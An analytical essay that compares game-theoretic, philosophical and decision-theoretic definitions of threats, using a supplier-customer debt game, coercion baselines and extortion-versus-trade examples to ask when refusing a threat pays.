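When the Defender's threat is credible but not capable, deterrence fails. The Defender would rather fight than concede, and the Challenger knows it. But the Challenger prefers conflict to the status quo, so it makes its demand and holds firm when the Defender resists.

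When neither threat is credible, deterrence succeeds. Conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, so the Challenger would back down if the Defender resisted. The Defender can therefore resist safely, and the Challenger, which prefers the status quo to backing down, demands nothing. If we change only the Challenger's ranking, so that it prefers conflict to backing down, the Defender would concede to avoid conflict, so the Challenger makes its demand and gets what it wants.

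Zagare concludes that deterrence requires a capable threat, but that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient. This conflicts with the view that only threats worth executing can deter only if we count fighting, rather than resisting, as the threatened move. When neither side wants a war, the Defender still wants to resist, because it expects the Challenger to back down before they have to fight. Every move that deters the Challenger is therefore one the Defender would choose to make, as Selten's standard requires. In the base game, the customer cannot back down after refusing, so the threat must also be credible in Zagare's sense.

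Even a threat with both properties may fail. In the three-move game, such a threat succeeds if the players know each other's preferences. When Zagare and Kilgour made the players unsure of those preferences, they always found an equilibrium in which nobody challenges the status quo, but there were usually others in which deterrence could break down.

Zagare disagrees most sharply with Schelling about tactics. Followers of Schelling recommend committing irrevocably to a hard line, like a driver in Chicken who pulls the steering wheel off its column. Zagare prefers to offer cooperation as long as the other side cooperates. He cites Vesna Danilovic's 2002 study of attempts to protect allies, which found that a state's interests in a region predicted the outcome much better than its bargaining tactics did. He also cites Stephen Quackenbush's 2011 test of the theory's predictions against the historical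 record, which found general support for them.

This evidence comes from an advocate of the theory, and tests like Quackenbush's require estimating what governments wanted, which is hard. Danilovic's result may mean only that governments rarely manage to bind themselves. It doesn't show that a commitment would fail if a government could not reverse it and its opponent knew this.

### A formal definition from cryptography

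Selten's standard requires players to take the best available action at every point of a game. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, found this too demanding for players with limited computing power. In one of their games, the first player picks a secret string and sends a scrambled version of it, and the second player wins by naming the original. For any particular message, some program has the right answer written into it, so a second player who always replied optimally would have to break the code. But failing to break it doesn't threaten the first player, who benefits from the failure.

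They therefore defined a threat directly, so they could exclude threats without requiring optimal play everywhere. Their definition covers two players who move in turn and know all earlier moves, and it assumes for simplicity that no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes. A *history*, *h*, is the list of moves so far. A *profile*, *σ*, gives each player a complete strategy. *O*(*σ*) is the outcome of playing *σ* from the start, *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, and E is the expected value, which matters if strategies involve chance. The definition has three parts.

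- Let *τ* be an action, or a lottery over actions, that the player who moves at *h* could choose. Cont(*h*, *σ*, *τ*) is the set of profiles that prescribe *τ* at *h* and otherwise differ from *σ* only after *h*. Cont(*h*, *σ*, *σ*) is the corresponding set in which the player keeps to *σ* at *h*.
- A profile is *threat-free on h* if, under that profile, no player faces a threat at any history after *h*.
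- Player *i*, who moves at *h*, *faces a threat* at *h* with respect to *σ* if there is some *τ* for which E[*u*ᵢ(*O*(*π*))] > E[*u*ᵢ(*O*(*π′*))]. Here *π* is the unique profile in Cont(*h*, *σ*, *τ*) that is threat-free on *h*, and *π′* is the unique such profile in Cont(*h*, *σ*, *σ*).

A *threat-free Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces a threat at any history. The definition of a threat refers to itself but isn't circular, because nothing comes after the last move and we can work backwards from there.

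A player faces a threat if it would gain by departing from the plan, provided that everyone then responded sensibly. In the base game, take the profile in which the customer pays and the supplier would sue if it didn't. If the customer refused, suing would give the supplier 0 and relenting would give it 1, so the only threat-free continuation is that the supplier relents, which gives the customer 4. If the customer pays, it gets 2 whether the supplier planned to sue or relent, and both plans count as threat-free because a plan for a refusal that never happens affects nobody's payoff. Since 4 is more than 2, the customer faces a threat, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium but not a threat-free equilibrium. The only threat-free equilibrium is that the customer refuses and the supplier relents.

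In the variant, a sensible supplier would sue a customer who refused to pay, leaving the customer with 0 instead of 2. The customer therefore faces no threat, and paying to avoid a lawsuit is a threat-free equilibrium.

In both games this gives the same answer as subgame perfection. The two standards would differ if a customer in the base game who refused to pay got only 1 even when the supplier relented, perhaps because the customer needs the next delivery. The customer would then pay regardless of what the supplier planned to do. Subgame perfection still rules out a plan to sue, since suing would be a mistake if the customer ever refused. But a threat-free equilibrium can include this plan, because it doesn't keep the customer from doing anything it would like to do. The moves players actually make in a threat-free equilibrium always match those in some subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the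 two standards differ only over plans that the players never have to carry out.

For real protocols, Gradwohl and colleagues add a margin of error, since an opponent always has a tiny chance of guessing a secret. A player then faces a threat only if deviating from its planned move would leave it better off by more than the margin, whichever threat-free continuations follow the two moves. They also apply the test to whole rounds of play, because threats too small to count individually could otherwise add up.

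The definition covers some situations that nobody would ordinarily call threats. In another of their games, both players get 2 if both send the message 0, and both get −2 if only one of them does. Otherwise the second player has to guess the first player's secret, and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Suppose that both plan to avoid 0. The first player almost always wins, and avoids 0 because, under the second player's plan, sending it would give both players −2. But if the first player did send 0, a sensible second player would also send 0, and both would be better off. Under the definition, the first player therefore faces a threat, even though the second player has demanded nothing and would do better if the first player ignored its plan.

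### The supplier's letter under each definition

The word "threat" now has almost opposite uses. Zagare applies it to both credible and empty threats, whereas Gradwohl and colleagues apply it only to empty ones. Schelling differs from both, defining a threat as a commitment to do what one would rather not do.

| Situation | Schelling's term | Credible by the supplier's preferences? | Does a customer who plans to pay face a threat, as Gradwohl and colleagues define it? | What a rational customer does |
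|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game, letter alone | Threat, but a bluff | No | Yes | Refuses |
| Base game, letter and binding contract | Threat | No, but the supplier can't relent | No | Pays |
| Variant, letter alone | Warning | Yes | No | Pays |

Schelling would class Zagare's credible threats as only warnings. A threat in Schelling's sense fails Zagare's test of preferences for credibility, so it needs something like the contract to make it work.

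The definitions conflict less over what the customer should do. Selten's standard allows the contract as long as we include signing it as a move in the game, and the supplier would want to make that move.

An agent that wants to ignore threats needs to know which definition it is using. If it ignores only threats as Gradwohl and colleagues define them, it ignores only bluffs, which a rational agent does without modifying itself. If it ignores every penalty that the other side would rather not impose, it also ignores the contract and gets 0 in the base game.

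### Whether people carry out costly threats

Economists have often tested whether people punish others at a cost to themselves. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer proposes how to split a sum of money with a responder. They split it that way if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so by backward induction the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible. Rejecting an offer of $2 out of $10 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8.

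*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries, all from experiments with real money. The median sum to be divided was $10, though a few experiments used far more. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers.

The rejection rate averages over all offers, many of them generous, so it understates how readily people punish low ones. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, most responders reject offers of 20% or less. A proposer who relied on responders to act in their own financial interest would often get nothing. But Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when the sum was larger, so people seem to weigh the cost of punishing.

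Responders who reject low offers may still be acting on their own preferences. On the usual interpretation, they would rather lose some money than put up with unfair treatment. A responder who would rather have nothing than accept $2 is therefore like the supplier in the variant, who gains by suing. For this responder, rejecting the offer is the credible move, as Selten's standard predicts.

In some of the experiments, responders had to name the lowest share they would accept before they saw an offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that these responders were less willing to accept, and that proposers offered them more. People may find it easier to set a tough policy in advance than to turn down money they have been offered. But the proposers couldn't see the limit before making their offers, so this wasn't the kind of commitment Schelling had in mind.

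Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested a shorter version of the chain-store game, in which one monopolist faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. In any single period, weak monopolists earned more by tolerating an entrant, while strong ones earned more by fighting. Some sessions included strong monopolists and others did not. In both, weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, although backward induction implies that they should never fight when every monopolist is known to be weak.

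The experiment supports Selten's hunch about how people play, but not any particular explanation of it. Jung and colleagues rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and found that behaviour also departed from more general models of the same type. The entrants may still have had doubts about the monopolists for reasons the experimenters didn't introduce. In Kreps and Wilson's model, with eight entrants and Selten's payoffs, the first entrant would stay out if it believed there was more than a 1 in 256 chance that the monopolist was strong.

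Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) accept that the weak monopolists fought, but think the experiment simplified the players' choices too much to support conclusions about real markets. They also describe a classroom experiment by Capra and colleagues in which incumbents only sometimes achieved a monopoly. In their view, economists still lack an experimental design that reliably produces predatory pricing.

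For ideally rational agents, the experiments are mainly useful for checking assumptions. The induction in the chain-store game requires every player to be certain of the others' payoffs and reasoning, even after seeing moves that a rational player would never make. People lack that certainty, and Kreps and Wilson showed that even a little doubt can make fighting worthwhile. If agents had no such doubt, we could learn almost nothing from the experiments about what they would do. Rejection rates also can't settle the dispute between Kavka and Gauthier, which is about what rationality requires, not how often people carry out failed threats.

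## Threats as proposals that leave the target worse off

Schelling and Selten both used the threatener's payoffs to ask whether it would rather punish or relent. Most philosophers who write about coercion look at the target instead. On their account, a threat is a proposal that would leave the target worse off than it would otherwise be, and an offer is one that would not. A kidnapper who would enjoy killing his hostage is therefore making a threat, just as a reluctant one is, because the killing would leave the family worse off in both cases.

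Whether a proposal leaves the target worse off depends on the situation we compare it with, called the *baseline*. Philosophers disagree about which situation that should be.

### Nozick's account

The philosopher Robert Nozick started the modern debate with his essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition, in which P coerces Q if and only if

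1. P wants to stop Q from choosing some action A,
2. P communicates a claim to Q,
3. according to the claim, P will respond to A in a way that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A,
4. Q finds the claim credible,
5. Q does not do A, and
6. Q refrains partly to make P's response less likely.

The fifth condition means that a failed threat is not coercion. If the customer in the base game refuses to pay despite the supplier's letter, the supplier has threatened the customer but not coerced it.

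The list alone does not separate threats from offers. A robber will hurt you if you keep your money, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday if you keep yours. Both make keeping the money less attractive than handing it over. To tell them apart, we compare the outcome the target likes less with the baseline. People who keep their money don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. They do normally go without the holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer.

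Nozick described his baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" is ambiguous, because it can mean what we predict people will do or what we think they ought to do. His best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave could have predicted, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated, since nobody ought to beat him at all.

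When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the course of events without beatings, so the owner is threatening him. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* contrasts this with another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now also demands an unpleasant favour. Morally, the dealer should presumably supply no drugs, but the addict would prefer the usual sale, and Nozick suggests that the dealer is making a threat. If recipients always prefer the baseline that is better for them, his rule classifies a proposal as a threat whenever refusal would leave them worse off than at least one of the baselines.

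### Taking the proposer away

A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they would usually be, but most people would say the merchant is only making a poorer offer. Harry Frankfurt used this example against Nozick and proposed what a lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls the "subtraction baseline", which is the situation without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant, customers would not have the goods at all, so being able to buy them at a higher price does not leave them worse off.

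The baselines can give different results. Suppose two pharmacists each ask a patient for $50 for an urgently needed medicine, and a patient who refuses to pay gets no medicine. One runs a private pharmacy, where $50 is a fair price. The other works at a public pharmacy and must dispense the medicine for free, but always demands a bribe. The table also includes Nozick's examples, and its last column assumes that no other slave owner or drug dealer would step in.

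| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen | Compared with having no proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pharmacist asks for $50 | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| Public pharmacist asks for a $50 bribe | Offer | Threat | Depends on who would replace the pharmacist |
| Owner will skip a beating in return for a task | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Dealer asks for $20 and a favour | Threat | Offer | Offer |

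Without the corrupt pharmacist, the counter might be empty and the patient would get no medicine, which makes the demand for a bribe an offer. But if an honest pharmacist had the job instead, the patient would get the medicine for free, so the demand is a threat. The result therefore depends on who, if anyone, replaces the proposer. The comparison is even less clear when the target exists only because the proposer simulated it, since removing the proposer also removes the target.

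David Zimmerman compares a proposal with what the target would have had if the proposer had not interfered, with everything else unchanged. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for barely enough to live on. The job is better than nothing, but the employer has also stopped anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman compares the job with what the person could have had by leaving, and concludes that the offer is coercive. On another reading, the employer coerces the person by preventing the boats, and then exploits the result by making the offer.

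Michael Gorr thought that if the target's preferences matter when the other baselines disagree, they should matter in every case. But most of us would prefer free electricity, so by that baseline a company that cuts off customers who don't pay is threatening them. Gorr accepted some odd results of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he would say that Smith coerces Jones if Jones hates Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee.

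Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral standard instead. He calls a proposal a threat if the proposer would make a target who refuses worse off than the target *ought* to be, often by violating the target's rights. A threat coerces only if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This condition excludes trivial threats, and whether it is met depends on what the threatener demands. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it might not excuse murder.

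### The baseline in the base game

Suppose first that the baseline is the base game, in which there is no proposal or commitment and the customer gets 4. Once the supplier has signed the contract with the collection firm, the customer gets 2 by paying and 0 by refusing. Both are less than 4, so the supplier has made a threat. A letter without a contract is an empty threat, but still a threat, because the lawsuit it describes would leave the customer with 0.

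In the variant, a customer who knows the supplier's payoffs gets 2 with or without a letter, so the letter does not leave the customer worse off. Under this baseline the letter is not a threat, which agrees with Schelling's view that it is a warning.

The moral baseline can give a different answer, and we can't work it out from the payoffs alone. The base game's payoffs also fit a gangster who demands protection money from a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper gets 4 if the gangster leaves the shop alone, 2 after paying, and 0 if the gangster smashes the windows. Smashing them is more trouble than it is worth to the gangster. The shopkeeper ought to have both the money and the windows, so the gangster is making a threat. But the customer owes the supplier money, and creditors are normally entitled to sue. A lawsuit doesn't leave the customer worse off than it ought to be, so under the moral baseline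 the supplier is not making a threat, even with the contract.

### Extortion and trade with the same payoffs

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In his example, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000. Both are better off if he pays than if she presses the button, just as a buyer and a seller can both be better off agreeing on a price than not trading.

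A trade can have the same numbers. Suppose that Alice has no button but owns a spare machine part, which will cost her $500 to scrap if nobody takes it. Bob has all of his $10,000 in a business that will fail without the part, and Alice offers to sell him the part for $1,000. The table lists Alice's final wealth first.

| | Bob pays $1,000 | Bob refuses and Alice does as she said | Alice proposes nothing |
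|---|---|---|---|
| Button | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 | $10,000, $10,000 |
| Machine part | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 | $9,500, $0 |

Once Alice has made her proposal, Bob faces the same choice in both stories. The stories differ only in the last column, which describes something that has not happened.

Baumann gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well.

- The threatener stands to gain much more than it could lose. Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500, so her ratio is 2.
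- Compared with giving in, the target has little to gain from resisting and much to lose. Bob could save $1,000 or lose another $9,000, so his ratio is one ninth.
- The punishment hurts the target much more than the threatener. Alice would destroy $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500, which is a ratio of 20.

The corresponding ratios in the base game are 3, 1 and 4. The second ratio is the least favourable to the threatener. Bob should pay if he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button, compared with 50% for the target in the base game.

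Bob can make extortion harder by preparing a counterthreat. In Baumann's example, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, which lowers the first ratio from 2 to 0.4 and the third from 20 to 4.4.

Baumann also thinks that giving in to Alice's extortion encourages others to threaten Bob, while buying her machine part encourages others to bring him useful things. Bob would therefore want to prevent extortion and attract offers of trade.

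However, Baumann needs a "default option" to define extortion. Trade makes both sides better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make the other side worse off than the default unless it hands something over. He suggests that the default might be what someone would do if they were "just maximizing" their own utility. Under this default, a supplier in the base game that has not made a commitment would write off the debt, so threatening to sue is extortion. But signing the contract with the collection firm also maximises the supplier's utility if the contract makes the customer pay. The suggestion works only if we exclude actions that the supplier takes to influence the customer, which leads to a different definition, based on the proposer's reasons.

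According to Baumann, a law that punishes people for failing to help a stranger in an emergency is technically extortion if a pure egoist would not otherwise help. But most people benefit from such a law and consider it legitimate, and Baumann says we could also interpret it as a trade.

### Armstrong's game tree

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* puts the default into the game as a possible move. The extorter can leave things alone or make a threat. If it makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong requires that

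- surrender is the best outcome for the extorter,
- surrender is worse for the victim than the default,
- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default, and
- carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default.

The base game meets all four conditions if the default is that the supplier writes off the debt, which gives the customer 4 and the supplier 1. The variant fails the third condition because the supplier would rather sue than back down. Armstrong in effect adds a baseline to Schelling's definition. In his terms, a negotiator who threatens to walk away from a deal makes a threat but does not commit extortion, as long as the other side ends up no worse off than under the default.

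Armstrong thinks extortion is hard to recognise in practice because people disagree about the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. In a pay dispute, a union may treat the current wage as the default, while managers of a declining company say it is for the company to stay profitable.

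Even an impartial observer would be unsure about his other cases. Two people who will die unless they trade food for water might regard death as the default, though neither would ever let it happen. A photographer who sells compromising pictures back to an adulterous couple seems to be blackmailing them. It is less clear whether this is still blackmail if the couple merely wandered into a picture of someone else and the photographer asks for a fee to suppress it.

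### Where the default comes from

One LessWrong contributor, who defined blackmail in much the same way, doubted that the default outcome should be the baseline for comparison. By the time you receive a blackmail demand, you know that the default has not happened. The contributor asked why you should compare your options with that impossible outcome rather than another, such as a stranger giving you $1,000. The contributor suspected that "blackmail" is only the feeling of having already decided not to cooperate, for reasons you can't observe. If so, advice not to give in to blackmail leaves the difficult part to intuition.

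Commenters replied that the blackmailer could have left you alone but could not have produced a generous stranger. This rules out baselines the blackmailer could not bring about, but a blackmailer usually has many other options, and we still have to choose one as the baseline. Another suggestion was that the baseline is whatever takes the other party the least effort. Someone objected that a person who enjoys blowing up cars, and demands $10,000 not to blow up yours, is surely blackmailing you.

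Several commenters thought that the default depends on what people expect of each other. If a bystander demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child, many people would call it blackmail because they expect bystanders to rescue children, even though the child would also drown if the bystander weren't there. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public.

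Even a written contract may not settle whether a demand is extortion. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong describes a contract to build a car for £100 that doesn't mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, so the buyer, who much prefers black, sees no need to specify it. The builder then demands extra money not to paint the car green. The contract allows green, and the demand looks like extortion only because both sides took black for granted.

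A moral baseline makes the norm explicit, but it limits how we can use coercion in moral arguments. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) notes that people who disagree about whether capitalism is morally acceptable had assumed that whether it is coercive was a separate question, and that answering it could help settle their disagreement. If we must know what employers owe their workers before we can say whether a wage offer is coercive, we can't use the offer's coerciveness as evidence that it is wrong.

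Defenders of baselines can accept that the definition depends on something outside the game. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Wertheimer allows several baselines and chooses among them according to what is at issue. A court deciding whether a contract is valid, for example, may need a different baseline from someone predicting whether a threat will work. Armstrong thinks choosing *some* default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know what it is.

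The alternatives to a baseline also have problems. Joel Feinberg measures coercion by the pressure that the target feels. This avoids a moral judgement but doesn't reliably separate threats from offers, because an extremely tempting offer can also count as coercive. Mitchell Berman asks whether it would be wrong to carry out the threat, which again requires a moral judgement.

Armstrong's answer is reasonable for people who share a default or can agree on one, but it helps less when agents that want to ignore threats have different defaults. Suppose the customer in the base game sincerely believes that it owes nothing, while the supplier is sure that the customer owes the money and has signed the contract with the collection firm. The customer regards the contract as a threat and refuses to pay, the firm sues, and both sides end up with 0.

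## Threats as proposals made only because the target might give in

Some writers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, ask whether the supplier would have made the same proposal to a customer it knew would refuse. They set aside what the customer owes.

On this definition, a proposal is a threat if it meets two conditions:

1. Its maker would not make it to an agent known to refuse.
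2. The target would prefer that nobody had ever made it.

Together these conditions form the *refusal test*. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, uses the term "technical threat" for a proposal that meets both conditions. He used it in 2024 to object to some simulation proposals, in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

Neither condition alone is enough to make something a threat. A burger stall's offers meet the first condition, because the stall has no reason to make them to people who never buy burgers, but not the second, because hungry people welcome them. Rain meets only the second. People often wish it hadn't rained, but it rains just as hard whether or not they carry umbrellas.

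The umbrella example comes from the discussion of *Implicit Extortion*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One participant saw no clear line between asking $5 for a hamburger, asking $60 not to put a lock on someone's storage unit, and hinting that customers who don't tip get less carefully made lattes. The test proposed in reply was what happens when other people expect you to pay. You are worse off if they expect you to pay extorters, because more people will try to extort you, but better off if they expect you to pay trading partners, because more people will offer you things you want. The latte is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the barista treats customers who are known never to tip.

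The test also separates the two stories about Alice and Bob, in which the payoffs after Alice's proposal were identical. If Alice knew that Bob would refuse, she wouldn't threaten to press her button, and Bob would rather she had never mentioned the button. In the other story, Bob is glad that Alice offers him the machine part, because his business would otherwise fail.

### The base game and the variant

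In the base game, the proposal is the supplier's contract with the firm that always sues, and it counts as a threat. The supplier wouldn't sign if the customer were sure to refuse, because it would get 0 by signing and 1 by not signing. The customer would prefer that the supplier had never signed, because the customer gets 4 without a contract and at most 2 with one.

In the variant, the supplier gets 2 from suing a customer who is certain to refuse and 1 from writing off the debt. It would sue even that customer, so its announcement fails the first condition and is not a threat.

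Schelling's definition gives the same two answers, but it differs from the refusal test when a threatener has changed its own incentives. Once the supplier has deposited a bond that makes it prefer suing, Schelling would regard its message as in effect a warning. But the supplier wouldn't have deposited the bond if it had known that the customer would refuse, because it would end up with 0 instead of 1. Under the refusal test, the bond and the message together are therefore a threat.

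This definition also classifies the kidnapper who would enjoy killing his hostage differently. If he took the hostage only to collect a ransom, he is making a threat, because he wouldn't have done so if he had known that the family wouldn't pay. If he would have taken and killed the hostage anyway, his demand is not a threat, odd as that sounds, because a reputation for never paying ransoms would not have protected the family.

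### Choosing a policy that others can predict

According to *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action with the best effects from now on. A customer who follows it will pay once there is a contract, and a supplier that foresees this will sign.

The refusal test comes from people who favour other theories, mainly *updateless decision theory* and *functional decision theory*. Soares set out functional decision theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI theorist. People often call this family logical decision theories. The details differ, but broadly, an agent picks the policy it would be best to have, given that others may predict that policy and act on their prediction. It then follows the policy even when another action would have better effects.

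A standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to pay once he was safe, so the driver predicts that he won't and leaves him behind. A functional decision theorist would pay, so he gets the ride without having to sign anything beforehand.

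By the same reasoning, the customer in the base game should refuse. The table assumes that the supplier can tell which policy the customer has before deciding whether to sign.

| Customer's policy | Supplier's payoff if it signs | Supplier's payoff if it doesn't | What the supplier does | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if there is a contract | 4 | 1 | Signs | 2 |
| Refuse even if there is a contract | 0 | 1 | Doesn't sign | 4 |

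In the variant, a policy of refusing gets the customer sued. Such a policy helps only when the supplier's plans depend on whether the customer will give in.

This reasoning isn't circular, because the refusal test identifies threats by the proposer's plans and the target's preferences, and a separate calculation shows that refusing them can benefit the target. The version in the discussion of Christiano's essay comes closer to being circular, because it defines extortion by the harm that comes from being expected to pay.

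The calculation depends on how well suppliers predict whether a customer will refuse. Suppose a customer who always refuses still faces a signed contract with probability *c*, perhaps because suppliers sometimes misjudge the customer. Refusing then yields 4(1 − *c*) on average, compared with 2 for a customer who always pays, so refusing is better only if *c* is less than one half.

It also requires the customer to refuse after a contract has appeared, when refusing can no longer prevent it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory is wrong, and he criticizes its advice about blackmail. A critic can grant that customers known to refuse do better on average and still hold that this customer, already facing a contract, should pay and get 2. This is the disagreement Kavka and Gauthier had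 about a threatener whose threat has failed, applied to a target whose refusal has failed to discourage the threat.

### Giving in some of the time

Always refusing hurts the target badly when a threat does arrive. Mikhail Samin, writing on LessWrong, proposed giving in sometimes, but rarely enough that the threatener would have done better on average without the threat.

He took the idea from *planecrash*, an online novel by Yudkowsky in which children learn to play the ultimatum game. Suppose you think an even split of $10 is fair and someone offers you $4, keeping $6. If you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer you half. If the offer is $1, you accept slightly less than 5/9 of the time. You still get something from most unfair offers, but the proposer always expects less from them than from an even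 split.

A commenter suggested a neater rule of accepting with a probability equal to the fraction you are offered. The proposer also does best here by offering half. But you would accept $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time, so you would give up far more money.

We can write Samin's rule for threats in general. Let *D* be what the threatener gets if you give in, *R* what it gets if you don't, and *F* its fair payoff. If you give in with probability *y*, it expects *yD* + (1 − *y*)*R*. This is less than *F* when

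*y* < (*F* − *R*)/(*D* − *R*).

Samin's example is a game of Chicken between two drivers. Each driver gets −100 in a crash, and a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5. Samin takes the fair payoff to be 2, which the drivers could get on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver commits to going straight, the formula gives 102/105, or about 97.1%. You swerve slightly less often than that, 97% of the time, so the other driver expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2.

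A driver who swerves alone must get −1 for the coin toss to average 2. You would therefore expect about −4 against a committed driver under Samin's rule, compared with −1 if you always swerved and −100 if you never did. You accept the extra loss of about 3 to make the commitment unprofitable.

In the base game, suppose the supplier's fair payoff is the 1 it gets without a threat. The customer can then pay slightly less than a quarter of the time without making the threat worthwhile. If it pays 24% of the time, a supplier that signs expects 0.96, and the customer expects 0.48 instead of the 0 it would get by always refusing. If suing left the supplier with −100 instead of 0, the customer could pay 97% of the time, because even a small risk of having to sue would deter the supplier.

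These figures depend on what counts as fair. If the customer owes the money, the supplier's fair payoff may be 4, and the customer should pay every time. The dispute over baselines therefore still matters, but less when the two sides nearly agree. Someone who asks for $6 when you think $5 is fair loses the deal only about one time in six. A critic of the rule pointed out that real negotiations cover many issues, so views of fairness could differ much more widely, and randomizing could then be almost as wasteful as never giving in. But if you adjusted your idea of fairness whenever deals fell through, others could exploit that.

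Randomly rejecting unfair offers works less well when the proposer can make another offer. Suppose you accept only fair offers after rejecting an unfair one. A proposer can ask for $9, which you accept about half the time, and offer an even split if you refuse. Samin calculated that this proposer averages $7. He suggested rejecting every early offer, bargaining until the other side will go no further, and only then deciding at random whether to accept. A commenter objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as another deal falling through, and that a rule against reopening talks would prevent many useful trades.

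### Mortgages, rent and taxes

Some demands sound like threats but aren't, and people who ignored them could lose their homes. One commenter gave the example "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house", and Samin agreed that this isn't a threat if repossession is in the lender's interest anyway. He said the same about rent, because a landlord who evicts a tenant usually wants to let the flat to someone who will pay.

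But repossession sometimes costs a lender more than it recovers. Once such a lender has handed over the money, it is in the same position as the supplier in the base game, and its commitment to repossess, considered by itself, is a threat. The loan as a whole is a trade. The lender would not have made the loan to someone it knew would default, but the borrower is glad to have it, so the loan fails the second condition for a threat.

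The base game has the same ambiguity, because it begins after the customer has received the goods. If it began a month earlier, the supplier might be willing to deliver on credit only because it has a contract with the collection firm. A customer who wants the goods would not wish that the supplier had never made this offer, and a customer known to ignore such contracts would get no credit. So to apply the refusal test, we have to decide how much of an arrangement counts as the proposal.

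Taxes are harder to classify. Someone discussing Yudkowsky's fiction considered a kingdom that crucifies people for not paying their taxes. If fear of crucifixion doesn't make anyone pay more, the kingdom gains nothing and wastes materials. Banishing killers, by contrast, protects the people they leave behind even if it deters no one. The crucifixions therefore meet the first condition, unlike the banishment. Whether ordinary taxes meet the second condition depends on the alternative they are compared with, because most taxpayers would like their own bill to disappear but many would not want to abolish taxes for everyone.

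Samin thinks taxes are somewhat like threats but not clearly unfair, since they pay for good government. He is more sceptical about criminal punishment. Prison can stop people from committing more crimes while they are inside, but he argues that punishment meant only to deter won't work on smarter agents. A commenter replied that the state would punish a defiant individual anyway to influence everyone else. The commenter added that if people want less crime, a smarter population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as ours does. Samin answered that a society of smart people would overthrow an unfair government, which may be true but doesn't explain why they would give up a law against theft that nearly all of them want.

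### Threats from stones

A threatener might try to defeat a policy of refusal by becoming unable to respond to it. Samin imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it. The stone does the same thing whatever the target does, so refusing seems pointless. He recommends treating it like any other threatener, because people who give in to stones will have more thrown at them.

One commenter objected that you would surely swerve if a boulder rolled towards your car, or if an animal too simple to predict your decisions ran at you. If agents who refuse threats make an exception for these, threateners have a reason to look like them.

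Samin replied that what matters is why the boulder is there. You should swerve to avoid one that came loose by itself, because no policy of yours would have kept it on the hillside. If someone sent the boulder, or turned themselves into one, because they expected some drivers to swerve, it is a threat, even if they never thought about you specifically. Another commenter added that whoever gains from your swerving is the agent you are dealing with. Companies do something similar when they choose to have complaints handled by staff who have no authority to offer a refund.

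This is consistent with the treatment of the bond, but the target must know how the stone got there. Suppose a customer in the base game can't tell whether a contract comes from a supplier that would have signed it anyway or from one that signed in the hope of being paid. If the first kind makes up a share *n* of all suppliers, and the second kind can tell which customers refuse, a customer who refuses faces a contract with probability *n*. By the earlier calculation, refusing is better if *n* is below one half. Above that, the customer does better by paying everyone, and the second kind of supplier then gains by signing too.

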